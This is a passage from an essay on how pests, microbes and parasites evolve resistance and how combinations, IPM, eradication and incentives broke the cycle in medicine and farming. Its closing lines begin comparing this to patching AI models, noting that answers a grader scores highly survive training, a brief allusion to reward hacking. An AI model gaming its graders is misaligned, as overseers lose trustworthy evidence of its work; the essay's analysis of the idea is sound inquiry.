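HIV treatment went through the same change about forty years later. In a 1987 trial of zidovudine in people with AIDS or severe symptoms, Fischl and colleagues recorded one death among 145 patients on the drug and 19 among 137 on a placebo. The organisers stopped the trial early because the benefit was so large. In 1989 Larder, Darby and Richman reported that virus from patients who had taken zidovudine for six months or more was often less sensitive to it.

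The British and French trial Concorde then followed 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms. Half were to start zidovudine immediately, and the others were to wait until they became ill. After three years, 92% of the immediate group and 94% of the other group were alive. Early zidovudine raised counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, but did not improve survival. Resistance probably contributed to this result, though Concorde did not directly compare resistant and susceptible infections.

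In Delta, an HIV trial published in 1996, adding didanosine to zidovudine cut deaths by 42% among people who had never taken zidovudine. The benefit was smaller among people who had taken zidovudine before. Many of them probably carried virus resistant to it, so most of the treatment's effect would have come from didanosine.

Gulick and colleagues compared three drugs with two or one in 97 HIV patients who had already taken zidovudine for at least six months. After 24 weeks, the amount of virus in the blood was below 500 copies per millilitre in 28 of 31 patients on zidovudine, lamivudine and indinavir, 12 of 28 on indinavir alone, and none of 30 on zidovudine and lamivudine. Two drugs could therefore do worse than one when the virus already resisted one of the pair.

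The next stage of that trial is one of the best direct comparisons of combination and sequential use in any disease. Gulick and colleagues offered all three drugs to everyone. By 100 weeks, the virus was below 500 copies in 78% of the patients who had started all three together, but in only 30–45% of those who had started with one or two and added the rest later. All the patients eventually had access to the same drugs, so the difference came from whether they started them together or in sequence. The models in the REX Consortium's review also favoured combination over sequential use.

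HIV makes billions of new virus particles a day in an untreated patient and often makes copying errors. If a single mutation can defeat a drug, nearly every patient is therefore likely to carry some virus that resists it. Escaping three unrelated drugs usually takes several mutations in the same virus, and the drugs also suppress the copying that would produce those mutations. Suppression can last for decades if patients keep taking effective drugs. The drugs don't cure HIV, because the virus survives in dormant cells and returns when treatment stops. Tuberculosis patients, by contrast, can eventually stop taking their drugs.

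### Malaria combinations and partial artemisinin resistance

After malaria parasites became resistant to chloroquine and then, in many places, to its replacement, sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, doctors turned to drug combinations based on artemisinin. Artemisinin drugs kill most of the parasites quickly but leave the body within hours, so a longer-lasting partner drug has to kill the rest.

In 2004, Adjuik and colleagues pooled individual patient records from 16 randomized trials. Adding three days of artesunate, an artemisinin drug, to an existing malaria treatment cut the odds of failure at 28 days by about three-quarters, not counting new infections. This was strong evidence for the combination. Its weakness was that the partner drug stays in the blood for days or weeks after the artemisinin has gone, so parasites that arrive during that time are exposed only to the partner drug.

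Partial artemisinin resistance means the drug clears parasites more slowly than before, although patients can still recover. Dondorp and colleagues described it in 2009 in western Cambodia, where parasites took a median of 84 hours to disappear, compared with 48 hours at a site in north-western Thailand. This leaves more parasites for the partner drug to kill. In parts of Southeast Asia, the parasites also became resistant to the partner drug piperaquine, and the combination began to fail.

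Partial resistance has also emerged in Africa, where most malaria deaths occur. GMJ News' *Artemisinin Resistance Surges in East Africa, Threatening Malaria Treatment Efficacy* (2026) describes an Imperial College London study that mapped its spread across the region. In Ethiopia, a national genetic survey found widespread resistance markers, including mutations linked to partial artemisinin resistance, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia's Growing Malaria Drug Resistance Posing Threat to Frontline Treatment* (2026). Yet the drugs still worked well in new trials there, according to LSHTM's *Malaria treatments remain highly effective in Ethiopia, new studies show*. Both findings can be true because a patient can recover from a partly resistant infection if the partner drug still works.

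A triple combination adds a second long-lasting partner drug, so that each partner can protect the other after the artemisinin has left the body. In 2020 van der Pluijm and colleagues reported a randomized trial of these combinations in eight countries. In Cambodia, Thailand and Vietnam, dihydroartemisinin-piperaquine cured 48% of patients by day 42, and adding mefloquine raised this to 98%. Where the standard two-drug treatment artemether-lumefantrine still worked, adding amodiaquine made almost no difference. The cure rate was 97% without it and 98% with it. Dhorda, a member of the trial team, describes side effects as generally comparable, with slightly more vomiting on the triple combinations.

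A larger trial enrolled nearly 2,700 patients in Asia and Africa. MORU, a tropical medicine research unit in Bangkok that helped run it, reports that two triple combinations were about as effective and safe as existing treatments. In Cambodia, where nearly all infections were resistant to artemisinin, artemether-lumefantrine plus amodiaquine worked better than artemether-lumefantrine alone. The argument that triple combinations will delay resistance is still based on mathematical models, because the trial compared cure rates rather than the spread of resistance over years. The University of Oxford reports that a phase 3 trial of a single product containing all three drugs began recruiting in Rwanda in September 2025.

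Some newer trials address other weaknesses in malaria treatment. In Gabon, researchers gave four existing drugs in a single dose, so patients had no later doses to miss. MedPath's *Single-Dose Malaria Treatment Achieves 93% Cure Rate in Phase 3 Trial* reports that 93% of patients were parasite-free after 28 days, compared with 90% on the usual three-day course. Another candidate combines lumefantrine with ganaplacide, a new kind of drug, instead of with an artemisinin. Health Policy Watch's *New malaria drug candidate exceeds cure rate for standard ACTs* reports a cure rate of 97.4%, compared with 94% for standard treatment. The most widely used combination already contains lumefantrine, so parasites resistant to lumefantrine could threaten both products.

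### Cycling and mixing in intensive care

In the tuberculosis and HIV trials, each patient took the drugs together. Hospital cycling and mixing usually expose a bacterium to one default drug at a time, and the models disagreed about which was better. Earlier hospital studies did little to settle the question. Van Duijn and Bonten (2014), in *Antibiotic rotation strategies to reduce antimicrobial resistance in Gram-negative bacteria*, attributed this to weak study designs and differences in what each hospital had actually done.

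*Evaluation of a Mixing versus a Cycling Strategy of Antibiotic Use* shows how one outbreak in a single unit can make whichever strategy is in use look worse. Researchers followed 969 patients in an eight-bed intensive care unit over 35 months. Slightly more patients acquired resistant bacteria during mixing, but an outbreak of *Burkholderia cepacia* from an outside source had added to the total. Without those cases, 19.3% of patients acquired resistant bacteria during mixing and 15.4% during cycling, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

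Van Duijn and colleagues published a much stronger test in 2018. Eight intensive care units in five European countries used each plan for nine months, in random order. A unit changed its preferred antibiotic every six weeks under cycling and with every new course of treatment under mixing. The choices were cephalosporins, piperacillin-tazobactam and carbapenems. Once a month, staff sampled every patient in the unit and tested for resistant Gram-negative bacteria.

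Resistant bacteria were found in 168 of 745 patients (23%) during cycling and 184 of 853 (22%) during mixing. After statistical adjustment, the rate under mixing was 1.04 times the rate under cycling, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.29. This interval makes a large benefit from mixing unlikely, though a reduction of around 10% remains possible. Deaths in intensive care did not differ between the two strategies.

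The result weakens Bergstrom, Lo and Lipsitch's prediction that mixing would do better than cycling, at least as a guide to choosing a hospital policy. It doesn't support cycling either, which they had expected to do little. Van Duijn and colleagues did not randomly assign any units to ordinary prescribing, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the two plans reduced resistance equally or not at all.

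The models may have left out factors that matter more than the schedule, such as patients who arrive already carrying resistant bacteria and doctors who depart from the default when a patient needs something else. The three antibiotic groups used as defaults were also all beta-lactams, a family that includes penicillin, and some bacterial enzymes destroy drugs from all three. Changing the default would have made little difference to bacteria with such an enzyme. A trial with less closely related antibiotics might turn out differently, but until someone runs one, a hospital has little reason to reorganise its prescribing around either plan.

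### Bed nets with two active ingredients

Insecticide-treated bed nets kill mosquitoes that try to bite people at night. For years nearly all of these nets relied on pyrethroids, and mosquitoes across much of Africa became resistant. Manufacturers responded by adding another ingredient. Piperonyl butoxide (PBO) kills few mosquitoes itself but blocks enzymes that break pyrethroids down. Pyriproxyfen makes female mosquitoes less fertile. Mosquito enzymes convert chlorfenapyr into its active form, which disrupts energy production in the insect's cells. Some of these enzymes belong to the family that breaks down pyrethroids, so pyrethroid resistance may make some mosquitoes more vulnerable to chlorfenapyr.

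Protopopoff and colleagues tested PBO nets in north-western Tanzania and published the results in 2018. After nine months, 29% of children in villages with PBO nets had malaria parasites, compared with 42% in villages with ordinary pyrethroid nets. After 21 months the figures were 45% and 62%. Some villages in both groups also had their houses sprayed, and the trial's design let the researchers separate the effect of spraying from that of the nets.

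Mosha and colleagues then compared all three additions with ordinary nets in another part of north-western Tanzania, in 84 groups of households. Accrombessi and colleagues tested two of them in 60 groups of villages in Benin. The two teams published their main results in 2022 and 2023.

| Net | Tanzania: children infected after 24 months | Benin: malaria cases per child per year, over two years |
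|---|---|---|
| Pyrethroid only | 45.8% | 1.03 |
| Pyrethroid and PBO | 40.7% | not tested |
| Pyrethroid and pyriproxyfen | 37.5% | 0.84 |
| Pyrethroid and chlorfenapyr | 25.6% | 0.56 |

Only the chlorfenapyr nets were clearly better than ordinary nets on these measures. Two trials on opposite sides of Africa agreed, so the benefit probably didn't depend on one local mosquito population. The PBO nets reduced infections in Tanzania after a year, but the advantage had largely gone by 24 months.

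The chlorfenapyr nets also became less useful. In Benin they had no clear advantage in the third year. In Tanzania infections were still less common in the chlorfenapyr group, although fewer than a quarter of people were still sleeping under the trial's nets by the end. Nets tear, people throw them away, and the chemicals wear off, so a loss of protection after two or three years does not by itself show that mosquitoes have become resistant to the new ingredient. A failed spray in an orchard was likewise weak evidence of resistance.

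These nets are also an imperfect test of the theory of combinations. The mosquitoes already resisted pyrethroids, so chlorfenapyr did much of the killing alone, and the pyrethroid did little to protect it against resistance. A better test would use two insecticides that both still work, compare nets containing both with nets containing only one, and follow the mosquitoes for many years.

### What trials of a few months can miss

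Randomization matters most when patients often recover anyway or when conditions change during the study. In the first streptomycin trial, some patients improved impressively on bed rest alone. Without that comparison group, doctors would have credited all such recoveries to the drug. Malaria also rises and falls with the rains, so researchers who compared one year with the next could credit a net for a drop in cases caused by a dry season.

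The number of separate populations in which resistance can evolve also matters. Tuberculosis bacteria can become resistant in one patient independently of other patients, so Bignall's 45 patients provided 45 nearly independent tests. Bacteria in an intensive care unit spread between patients, so van Duijn and colleagues had only eight units to compare, even though they sampled almost 1,600 patients. Mosquitoes can carry resistance genes between villages, which makes the groups in a net trial more alike than they would otherwise be.

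Trials can also end too soon to show which method is better. Suppose one mosquito in a thousand resists a new insecticide, and the odds of resistance double each year. After two years about 0.4% of mosquitoes are resistant, and after ten years about half are. Suppose another way of using the insecticide keeps resistance at one in a thousand. A two-year trial that tested 1,000 mosquitoes from each group would find about four resistant mosquitoes in the first group and one in the second. Chance could easily produce that difference, so researchers might conclude that the two methods were equally good.

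Trials for tuberculosis and HIV avoided this problem because resistance appeared in the patients themselves within months. Resistance to malaria drugs usually takes many years to spread through a region's parasites. Giving a few hundred patients a triple combination hardly changes the selection pressure on those parasites, because they mostly encounter other treatments. Researchers can track resistance genes for longer, or compare districts that introduce a new treatment at different times, but health authorities will often have to decide before the results arrive. If they wait until a third drug visibly improves cure rates, as it did in Cambodia, the parasites will already resist some of the drugs that the combination was supposed to protect.

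## Where the cycle was broken and where it returned

Few trials last long enough to show whether a country can stop relying on one failing chemical after another. Case histories cover decades, but nobody assigned their policies at random, so other causes are harder to rule out. Several of the best-documented cases are about cotton, which growers have sprayed very heavily.

### Sudanese cotton

In the Gezira, a large irrigation scheme in central Sudan, tenants grew the cotton and a central administration decided when to spray it. The main pest was the jassid, a small sap-sucking insect, and until about 1960 one spray a season was enough. Then DDT began to fail against jassids, while whiteflies and bollworms became serious pests. By 1980–81, the average was eight sprays, according to Bakker and colleagues. *Strategies for integrated cotton pest control in the Sudan* reports that the cost of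 crop protection rose tenfold in 20 years.

Some of the companies that sold the chemicals also decided how much to use. Under "package deals", a company took over all pest control and guaranteed growers a minimum yield. These deals covered 30,000 hectares in 1973 and 80,000 in 1978. The companies' sprays controlled bollworms at first but not whiteflies, whose sugary droppings make cotton sticky and hard to sell.

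The government eventually banned both package deals and DDT, but growers switched to other insecticides and kept spraying heavily. Spraying fell from eight times a season to about three, without reducing yields, after Sudan adopted integrated pest management (IPM). IPM relies first on natural enemies, crop practice and monitoring, and uses sprays only above a damage threshold. *Sudan Cotton Research and Production Scenarios* (Babiker, 2023) lists the old threshold as 200 adult whiteflies per 100 leaves and the new one as 600. An insurance scheme compensated early adopters if pests reduced their yields.

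Babiker's figures suggest that much of the earlier spraying had achieved little. Average yields were 3.8 kantars per feddan (the local units) both in 1925–50, when nobody sprayed, and in the 1970s, when growers sprayed five to nine times a season. They were 4.4 in 2001–06, with about three sprays. This comparison may understate the effect of spraying, because pests had multiplied since 1950 and unsprayed fields in the 1970s might have done much worse. In a 1980s trial that compared fields from the same period, unsprayed cotton yielded 3.79 kantars per feddan and cotton sprayed six times yielded 4.8, but the extra kantar was worth only about as much as the six sprays had cost.

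Castle (1999), in *Agricultural intensification and pest outbreaks*, disputes the idea that insecticides caused the crisis. He argues that more intensive farming from the late 1950s gave pests more food and better conditions, and that managers sprayed more because pests were already increasing. This could explain much of the rise in pests, but it is harder to square with results from large plots that researchers left unsprayed during an IPM project backed by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Natural enemies kept whiteflies and aphids at acceptable levels there, although the surrounding farming was just as intensive. Both explanations are probably partly right, since intensive farming can feed a pest while spraying kills its predators.

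Babiker's records, which end in 2006, show no return to the Gezira's old peak in spraying, though some seasons in the 1990s reached about five sprays. Sudan then adopted Bt cotton, and growers in the Bt areas did not spray against bollworm at all, according to a presentation published by ICAC (2014), an intergovernmental cotton body. But farmers complained of dying plants in the first Bt season, 2012–13, and Sebit, Abdalla and colleagues identified a stem-boring beetle as the cause in *A not of Resurgence of the Cotton Stemborer Sphenoptera gossypii Conte*. Bt toxins aimed at caterpillars do not normally kill beetles. Growers who stop spraying for one pest may need to watch for others that the sprays had controlled, though one bad season doesn't show that Bt cotton caused the outbreak.

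### Nicaragua's two attempts

Nicaraguan growers planted about 3,000 hectares of cotton before the 1950s and more than 150,000 by the mid-1960s. DDT made the expansion possible, and American advisers promoted it. *Yanqui Cotton Patch* (Francis, 2019) describes how another insecticide, methyl parathion, poisoned many people in 1952. The government banned methyl parathion in 1953, then lifted the ban at the growers' request.

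Cotton growers sprayed about five times a season in the mid-1950s and 28 times by the late 1960s. Many borrowed from banks whose loan contracts specified which chemicals to use and how often. A grower who sprayed less could therefore lose credit as well as part of the crop. Resistance spread, new pests appeared, and average yields fell by 15–30%.

Nicaragua introduced IPM in the 1970s with FAO's help. Researchers trained technicians, monitored insects, raised the damage thresholds and released parasitic wasps. Pesticide use fell by 30%, while yields and profits rose. The improvement did not last, because there were too few trained technicians and a drought brought outbreaks of whiteflies, leaf miners and bollworms. Banks also paid bonuses for unusually high yields, which made it risky for a grower to tolerate any damage. In the late 1970s growers used larger doses but did not spray more often,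 so a count of sprays would not have shown the relapse.

The Sandinista government tried again in 1982. It banned DDT and related compounds, set up a commission to control pesticide imports, and made growers act against boll weevils between seasons. Small plots of trap cotton attracted the weevils so that growers could kill them there. By 1984 the programme was one of the largest of its kind in Central America.

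Pesticide use fell again, but the later part of the decline is weak evidence that IPM worked. War kept IPM workers and pesticide inspectors out of the fields, pesticides became very expensive, and the cotton area shrank to 35,000 hectares by 1990. According to Francis, cotton was no longer profitable by the 1990s. A 2018 study found that soil in former cotton fields was still too contaminated for safe farming nearly 25 years after the last sprays.

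### Indonesian rice after the 1986 ban

The brown planthopper was an obscure insect until Asian farmers adopted high-yielding rice in the 1960s and 1970s. A female lays 200 to 400 eggs inside the leaf sheaths, where sprays don't reach them, and a generation takes about 22 days. In unsprayed fields, a small bug eats many of the eggs, and spiders eat the young. Insecticides kill both predators, so planthoppers can multiply even after a spray that kills most of the adults.

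*The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia* (Thorburn, 2015) describes how the Indonesian government encouraged this spraying. Farmers who bought seed on credit had to take insecticide with it, and by the mid-1980s pesticide subsidies cost more than $150 million a year. Plant breeders produced rice that planthoppers could not feed on, but within a few seasons new types of planthopper could. Spraying probably sped this up by killing predators, which let the planthoppers that could eat the new rice multiply faster. In 1985–86 planthoppers destroyed an estimated 275,000 hectares.

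Officials in Jakarta did not know at first how bad the damage was. Local staff did not want to embarrass their superiors, so the reported losses shrank at each level of the bureaucracy. An independent investigation began only after farmers from President Suharto's home village appealed to his brother. In late 1986 Suharto banned 57 formulations of broad-spectrum insecticides, began to phase out the subsidies and made IPM national policy.

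The government's first attempt to train farmers failed. It spent $4.19 million in seven months on lectures and leaflets but reached less than a tenth of the 10,300 farmers it had planned to train, and fewer than a quarter of those it reached entered a rice field during the course. In 1989 the government tried farmer field schools, in which about 25 farmers met weekly for a whole season. They counted insects, kept predators and pests together under netting to see which ate which, and often compared a plot sprayed by the official rules with one they managed themselves.

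Farmers who attended the schools went from an average of 2.8 insecticide sprays a season to less than one, and their yields were slightly higher than their neighbours'. More than a million had attended by 1999, when the national programme ended and the planthopper was no longer a serious problem. That was only about 2% of Indonesia's rice farmers and farm workers, so the schools alone can hardly explain the national improvement. The ban and the end of cheap insecticide affected everyone and probably caused much of the improvement.

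A different pest nearly led the government to reverse the policy. The journalist Elizabeth Pisani reported that ministers were reconsidering the ban after white stemborers, caterpillars that tunnel into rice stems, had destroyed 186,000 tonnes of rice. In the Indramayu district of Java, villagers and schoolchildren collected the eggs by hand instead. Farmers there then found that the adult moths emerged after the first heavy rain and died within a week if they found no young rice. They delayed sowing their seedbeds until the moths had died, and stemborers affected less than 5% of the crop, compared with 25% in neighbouring areas.

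The wider success ended after Suharto fell in 1998. Support for IPM dwindled, local governments took over the extension workers who advised farmers, and the agriculture ministry deregulated imports to make pesticides cheaper. The minister argued that farmers trained in IPM would still use them sensibly. Pesticide imports rose from $50 million in 2000 to almost $300 million in 2012, and dealers offered farmers free shirts and lotteries for trips to Mecca. Official figures cited by Thorburn show that planthopper outbreaks then returned.

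| Year | Hectares infested | Hectares destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24,152 | 608 |
| 2009 | 47,473 | 1,237 |
| 2010 | 137,768 | 4,602 |
| 2011 | 223,656 | 36,065 |
| 2012 | 30,174 | 242 |
| 2013 | 61,630 | 2,763 |

Thorburn thinks these figures greatly understate the damage. Rice Today, a magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, says Java lost more than 25,000 hectares in 2010 alone, over five times the official number.

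Deregulation was probably not the only cause. The government was promoting hybrid rice, which planthoppers attack readily, and 2010 and 2011 were very wet. Planthoppers also infested more than 3 million hectares in Thailand between 2009 and 2011, so the cause was partly regional, perhaps the neonicotinoid resistance that had spread across Asia. Indonesian policy may still have made the outbreak there worse.

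Planthoppers remain a problem in some districts. Kompas' *Planthoppers attack 650.5 hectares of rice in Banyumas* (2024) quotes a farmer who bought the most expensive insecticide he could find and still lost most of his crop. In East Java, a farmer told ANTARA (2025) that he had sprayed 12 times and the insects kept increasing. But some places have kept or revived the older approach. IPB University's *Rice Self-Sufficiency Achieved, Experts Warn of Planthopper and Stunt Virus Threats* (2026) describes a village, Besur, that pays for its own field school. An IPM practitioner there says costs fell and harvests rose by 3–5 tonnes per hectare. Indonesian farms averaged only about 4.5 tonnes per hectare in the 1980s, so better pest control is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

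### What five escapes had in common

Bakker and colleagues compared these three cases with cotton in Texas and bananas in Costa Rica. They divided each history into a period of expansion, a crisis and an escape, and sorted the causes into four groups: farming, the surrounding landscape, science and technology, and society, which includes laws, banks and markets. All four helped keep growers spraying, but the escapes depended mainly on science and society and came after heavy losses.

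Individual growers had limited control over pesticide use. Nicaraguan farmers could not change the terms of their loans, and Indonesian farmers could not stop their neighbours' sprays from killing spiders. In Costa Rica, managers of banana plantations got most of their advice from the pesticide industry, which recommended another insecticide when one failed. A ban on all insecticides in 1973 let natural enemies return, and the insect pests nearly disappeared within two years, which makes bananas the clearest case of spraying causing the pest problem.

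Adoption of IPM varied within Texas. Cotton growers on the High Plains agreed to plant late, so that pests emerging in spring would find nothing to eat. This works only if neighbours do it too, since one early field can feed the insects until the others are ready. In most of the rest of the state, a law required a short growing season and public advisers helped growers change. Few growers switched in the Trans-Pecos region, in the far west, which Bakker and colleagues attribute to a lack of coordination. Growers there also thought that IPM was complicated and doubted that it would work, so the lack of coordination may not have been the only obstacle. But research on IPM was available across the state, and evidently was not enough by itself to make growers switch.

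### Pink bollworm in Arizona and India

Pink bollworms are caterpillars that eat the seeds inside cotton bolls, where sprays have trouble reaching them. In 1995, according to the University of Arizona's *Cotton IPM* (2013), growers sprayed nearly all of Arizona's cotton several times against pink bollworm and other pests. Bt cotton arrived the following year. For the next decade Arizona growers also planted plenty of ordinary cotton as a refuge, and the pest stayed susceptible to Bt.

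In 2006 Arizona started a programme to eradicate the pink bollworm. Aircraft released billions of moths sterilised with radiation, and regulators let growers plant Bt cotton without refuges. A wild female that mates with a sterile male produces no caterpillars. If sterile males outnumber wild ones by *s* to 1 and compete equally well for mates, only 1/(1 + *s*) of the wild females have young. The population shrinks if its normal growth factor per generation, multiplied by that fraction, is less than 1.

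Releasing sterile moths is far more effective when Bt cotton has first reduced the wild population. Suppose a population with 10 million wild males would normally grow fivefold each generation, and aircraft release 10 million sterile males. Half the females still mate with wild males, so the population grows to two and a half times its size. If Bt cotton first cuts the wild males to 500,000, the sterile males outnumber them 20 to 1, and the number of wild males falls to about 119,000 in the next generation. If the releases stay the same size, the ratio keeps rising as the wild population shrinks. Even with no further reduction from Bt cotton, about 7,000 wild males remain after two generations and about 25 after three.

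Sterile moths also protect the Bt toxin, because a resistant survivor that mates with one has no offspring. Sterile moths could therefore replace the refuge.

Tabashnik (2021), in *Transgenic cotton and sterile insect releases synergize eradication of pink bollworm*, estimates that Arizona's pink bollworm population fell from more than 2 billion in 2006 to zero in 2013. In simulations and field data, Bt cotton and sterile moths together reduced the pest by more than their separate effects would suggest. The US government declared the pest eradicated from the country's cotton-growing areas in 2018. Its removal saved American farmers $192 million between 2014 and 2019. Insecticide use on Arizona cotton fell by 82%, partly because of the eradication and partly because growers had changed how they controlled whiteflies and other pests.

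Indian farmers began planting one-toxin Bt cotton legally in 2002 and two-toxin cotton in 2006. Pink bollworm in Gujarat was resistant to the first toxin by about 2010, and within several more years it was damaging two-toxin cotton across much of the country. In 2020 Kranthi and Stone reported that Indian farmers were spending more per hectare on insecticides than they had before Bt cotton.

Farmers were supposed to plant a refuge of ordinary cotton around their Bt fields, but few were willing to bear the crop damage. Many also grew varieties with a long season, which gave the pest extra generations each year. They planted one-toxin and two-toxin cotton in the same districts, so insects could overcome the toxins one at a time, as the moths did on mixed broccoli in Zhao and Cao's experiment. India had no comparable sterile-moth programme, and such a programme would have had to cover a far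 larger area with millions of small farms.

*Insecticide Management in Cotton* (Kabissa, 2019) lists China, India and Pakistan as countries where the pest has become resistant and spraying has increased. The failure is less clear in China, where Wan and colleagues reported in 2017 that resistance in the Yangtze valley began to rise, then declined as second-generation hybrid seed became common. Many farmers planted this seed to save money. About a quarter of the plants it produced made no toxin, so the farmers had accidentally created a refuge without setting aside separate land.

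### Cutting antibiotics on Danish and Dutch farms

Denmark banned avoparcin in 1995, and by the start of 2000 its farmers had stopped using all antibiotic growth promoters. Aarestrup and colleagues reported in 2010 that antibiotic use fell from 100 mg to 49 mg per kilogram of pig between 1992 and 2008, while the number of pigs raised per sow continued to increase. Critics had expected sick animals and lower output. More young pigs did need treatment for diarrhoea after farmers stopped using growth promoters, so antibiotics given as treatment offset part of the reduction.

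From 1995, Denmark also limited what vets could earn by selling the antibiotics they prescribed. Use in pigs rose again in the 2000s, so in 2010 the government introduced a "yellow card" for farms that used about twice the average. Those farms had to cut their use or face closer supervision at their own expense. Use in pigs fell by roughly a quarter between 2009 and 2011.

As Dutch farmers gave up antibiotic growth promoters, vets prescribed more antibiotics as treatment, and total use stayed about the same. The result resembled Sudan's after its ban on DDT. The Dutch government then set targets for total use, beginning with a 50% cut from the 2009 level by 2013. Every farm had to register its use, and an independent body compared farms and vets with one another. Sales fell from 495 tonnes in 2009 to about half that by 2012, and were about 70% below the 2009 level by the early 2020s.

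Resistance declined too, most clearly in chickens. In 2010, Dutch hatcheries stopped giving chicks a cephalosporin, one of a family of antibiotics that doctors also rely on. The share of *E. coli* from broiler chickens that resisted such drugs fell from about a fifth in the late 2000s to about 3% in 2014. Total antibiotic use was also falling, so the decline can't be attributed to the hatcheries' decision alone, but resistance to older drugs that farmers continued to use fell much less.

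### Keeping MRSA out of Dutch hospitals

Dutch hospitals have kept MRSA rare since the 1980s with a policy called "search and destroy". They isolate patients who are likely to carry it, such as people arriving from foreign hospitals, until they test negative. They also treat carriers to clear the bacteria, test other patients who may have caught MRSA, and send infected staff home. For decades MRSA made up about 1% of *S. aureus* bloodstream infections in the Netherlands, compared with more than 40% in Britain in the early 2000s.

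The policy works by ensuring that each carrier passes MRSA to fewer than one other person on average. If that average is 0.5, a patient who brings MRSA into a hospital leads to about two cases in total, including their own. At 0.9 the total is about ten, and above one the outbreak can continue indefinitely. Isolation is also much easier while carriers are few. British hospitals relaxed similar rules in the 1990s, after two very contagious strains had produced more carriers than there were isolation rooms.

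Isolation is expensive even when it works. One Dutch university hospital spent about €2.8 million on the policy in ten years and closed wards 29 times, according to Vriens and colleagues. They thought letting MRSA become common would have cost more. The Netherlands also uses few antibiotics in people, which probably helped keep MRSA rare, so the comparison with Britain doesn't measure the effect of isolation alone.

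Farms later became a new source of MRSA. In 2005 Voss and colleagues reported it in 6 of 26 pig farmers, when about 3 in 10,000 patients arriving at Dutch hospitals carried it. Hospitals began screening people who worked with pigs, and later those who worked with calves. The livestock strains spread less easily between patients than the usual hospital strains, so the policy survived, but staff had many more people to test and isolate.

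### Pneumococcal vaccines and the strains that replaced their targets

Pneumococci live harmlessly in many children's noses and throats but can cause pneumonia, meningitis and blood infections. Their outer coats come in more than 90 types. In 2000 the United States began vaccinating children against seven of these types, including those found on most penicillin-resistant strains. The vaccine targets the coat, so it works as well on resistant bacteria as on susceptible ones.

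Kyaw and colleagues found that serious infections with pneumococci less susceptible to penicillin fell by 57% between 1999 and 2004, from 6.3 to 2.7 per 100,000 people. The drop was 81% among children under two. Many unvaccinated adults also benefited, because they caught fewer of these bacteria from children.

But strains with other coats took over the space in children's throats. Strains with one of these coats, 19A, were often resistant to penicillin, and infections with the less susceptible ones rose from 2.0 to 8.3 per 100,000 children under two over the same period. Some of these bacteria descended from a strain the vaccine targeted, which had acquired the genes for a 19A coat from another pneumococcus. A newer vaccine added 19A and five other coats in 2010, and infections with 19A fell.

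Replacement then continued with other strains. In England and Wales, Ladhani and colleagues found in 2018 that serious pneumococcal disease was 37% below its level before the first vaccine but only 7% below its level just before the second. Manufacturers have since added more coats. Each vaccine creates an opening for strains that the next one must cover, but most replacement strains have been less likely to cause serious disease, and vaccinated children have remained far safer than before 2000.

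### Comparing the exits

These cases used five main ways to break the cycle, often more than one at a time. The table pairs a success with a failure for each, because an explanation based only on successes may miss something the failures lacked.

| Way out | Where it worked | Where it failed or fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Lower exposure | Cephalosporins in Dutch hatcheries | MRSA in Danish pigs |
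| Simultaneous barriers | Bt cotton and sterile moths in Arizona | Two-toxin cotton in India |
| Fewer organisms | MRSA control in Dutch hospitals | MRSA control in British hospitals |
| Changed incentives | Insurance for Sudanese growers | Bank bonuses in Nicaragua |
| Eradication | Pink bollworm in the United States | Screwworm in Central America |

Lower exposure removes the advantage of resistance, but it can't stop resistant organisms from arriving. Livestock MRSA spread from about 3% of Danish pig herds in 2008 to 88% in 2016, although farmers were using fewer antibiotics for most of that time. Sieber and colleagues traced much of the spread to farmers buying infected pigs. The antibiotics still in use and the zinc in feed probably helped the bacteria persist. Denmark's earlier success with avoparcin therefore depended on removing nearly all the selection for one kind of resistance,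 which the general reduction in antibiotic use did not do for MRSA.

Simultaneous barriers work when an organism that gets past one still meets another. Arizona's moths had to survive the toxin and then find a fertile mate, and resistance to the toxin could not help them find one. In India, both toxins acted in the caterpillar's gut, and the pest had already had years to adapt to the first. Whether all the barriers were in place and effective from the start mattered more than how many there were.

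Reducing the number of organisms helps against resistant and susceptible ones alike, so it need not favour resistance. But other organisms may fill the gap, as the pneumococci did. The approach has worked for decades in Dutch hospitals, though it is hard to start late, as British hospitals found.

The other methods tend not to last unless incentives also change. Sudanese growers could afford to wait for more whiteflies before spraying because someone else would cover the loss. Nicaraguan growers had the technical advice too, but the banks rewarded them for ignoring it. In Indonesia, farmers used less insecticide after the country made it more expensive, and sales rose after the country made it cheap again. The Indonesian case is more persuasive than the contrast between Sudan and Nicaragua because both changes happened in the same country, though much else changed there after 1998.

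Of these ways out of the cycle, only eradication can end the need for treatment, and only while the organism stays away. By the 2000s, releases of sterile flies had cleared the New World screwworm, whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals, from North and Central America as far south as Panama. Continued releases in Panama kept it out until 2023, when it got past the barrier, and by late 2024 it had reached Mexico. Pink bollworm could return to the United States in the same way. Eradicating the bacteria that cause most hospital infections is unrealistic because many of them also live harmlessly in healthy people.

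### The trouble with famous successes

Bakker and colleagues included only cases with a documented escape, so their five cases can show how growers escaped, but not how often growers who tried the same things succeeded. If 50 countries trained farmers in IPM and only five greatly reduced their spraying, a study of those five would still find that training preceded every success. The Trans-Pecos growers are a useful exception. They did not escape, and the study includes them only because other Texans did.

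The same selection bias affects the finding that countries escape the cycle after heavy losses. A country that changed course early would have had no crisis to document, so it would probably not have appeared in the study. Danish and Dutch farmers cut their antibiotic use while the drugs still worked well enough for them, because governments feared resistance in people. Heavy losses make change more likely, but the Danish and Dutch cases show that it can happen without them.

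Governments also tend to act in the worst year, and the next year is often better whatever they do. Indonesia's infested area fell by 87% between 2011 and 2012, helped by dry weather and a change of rice varieties. A nationwide pesticide ban at the end of 2011 would have appeared to cause the drop. Longer records reduce this problem, which is one reason to trust the two decades of data from Arizona more than a single good season in Besur.

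Whether a case counts as a success can also depend on when the account ends. A writer could fairly have called Indonesian rice a complete success in 1999 and a failure in 2011. Thorburn's evidence supports a judgment between the two. The methods reduced spraying without reducing harvests as long as the government kept insecticides expensive and supported the training. Afterwards, neither the schools nor the farmers they had trained could keep cheap pesticides out.

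## Arguments over whether patching AI models follows the same course

Language models do not reproduce as insects and bacteria do, so the comparison with pesticides works only if something else varies, survives the fix and passes on its traits. Writers on AI safety have had different candidates in mind, and evidence about one may be of little use in assessing another.

| What adapts | What varies | What survives | How it carries over |
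|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours inside one model during training | The model's answers to the same task | Answers that the grader scores highly | Training changes the parameters, which makes similar answers more likely |
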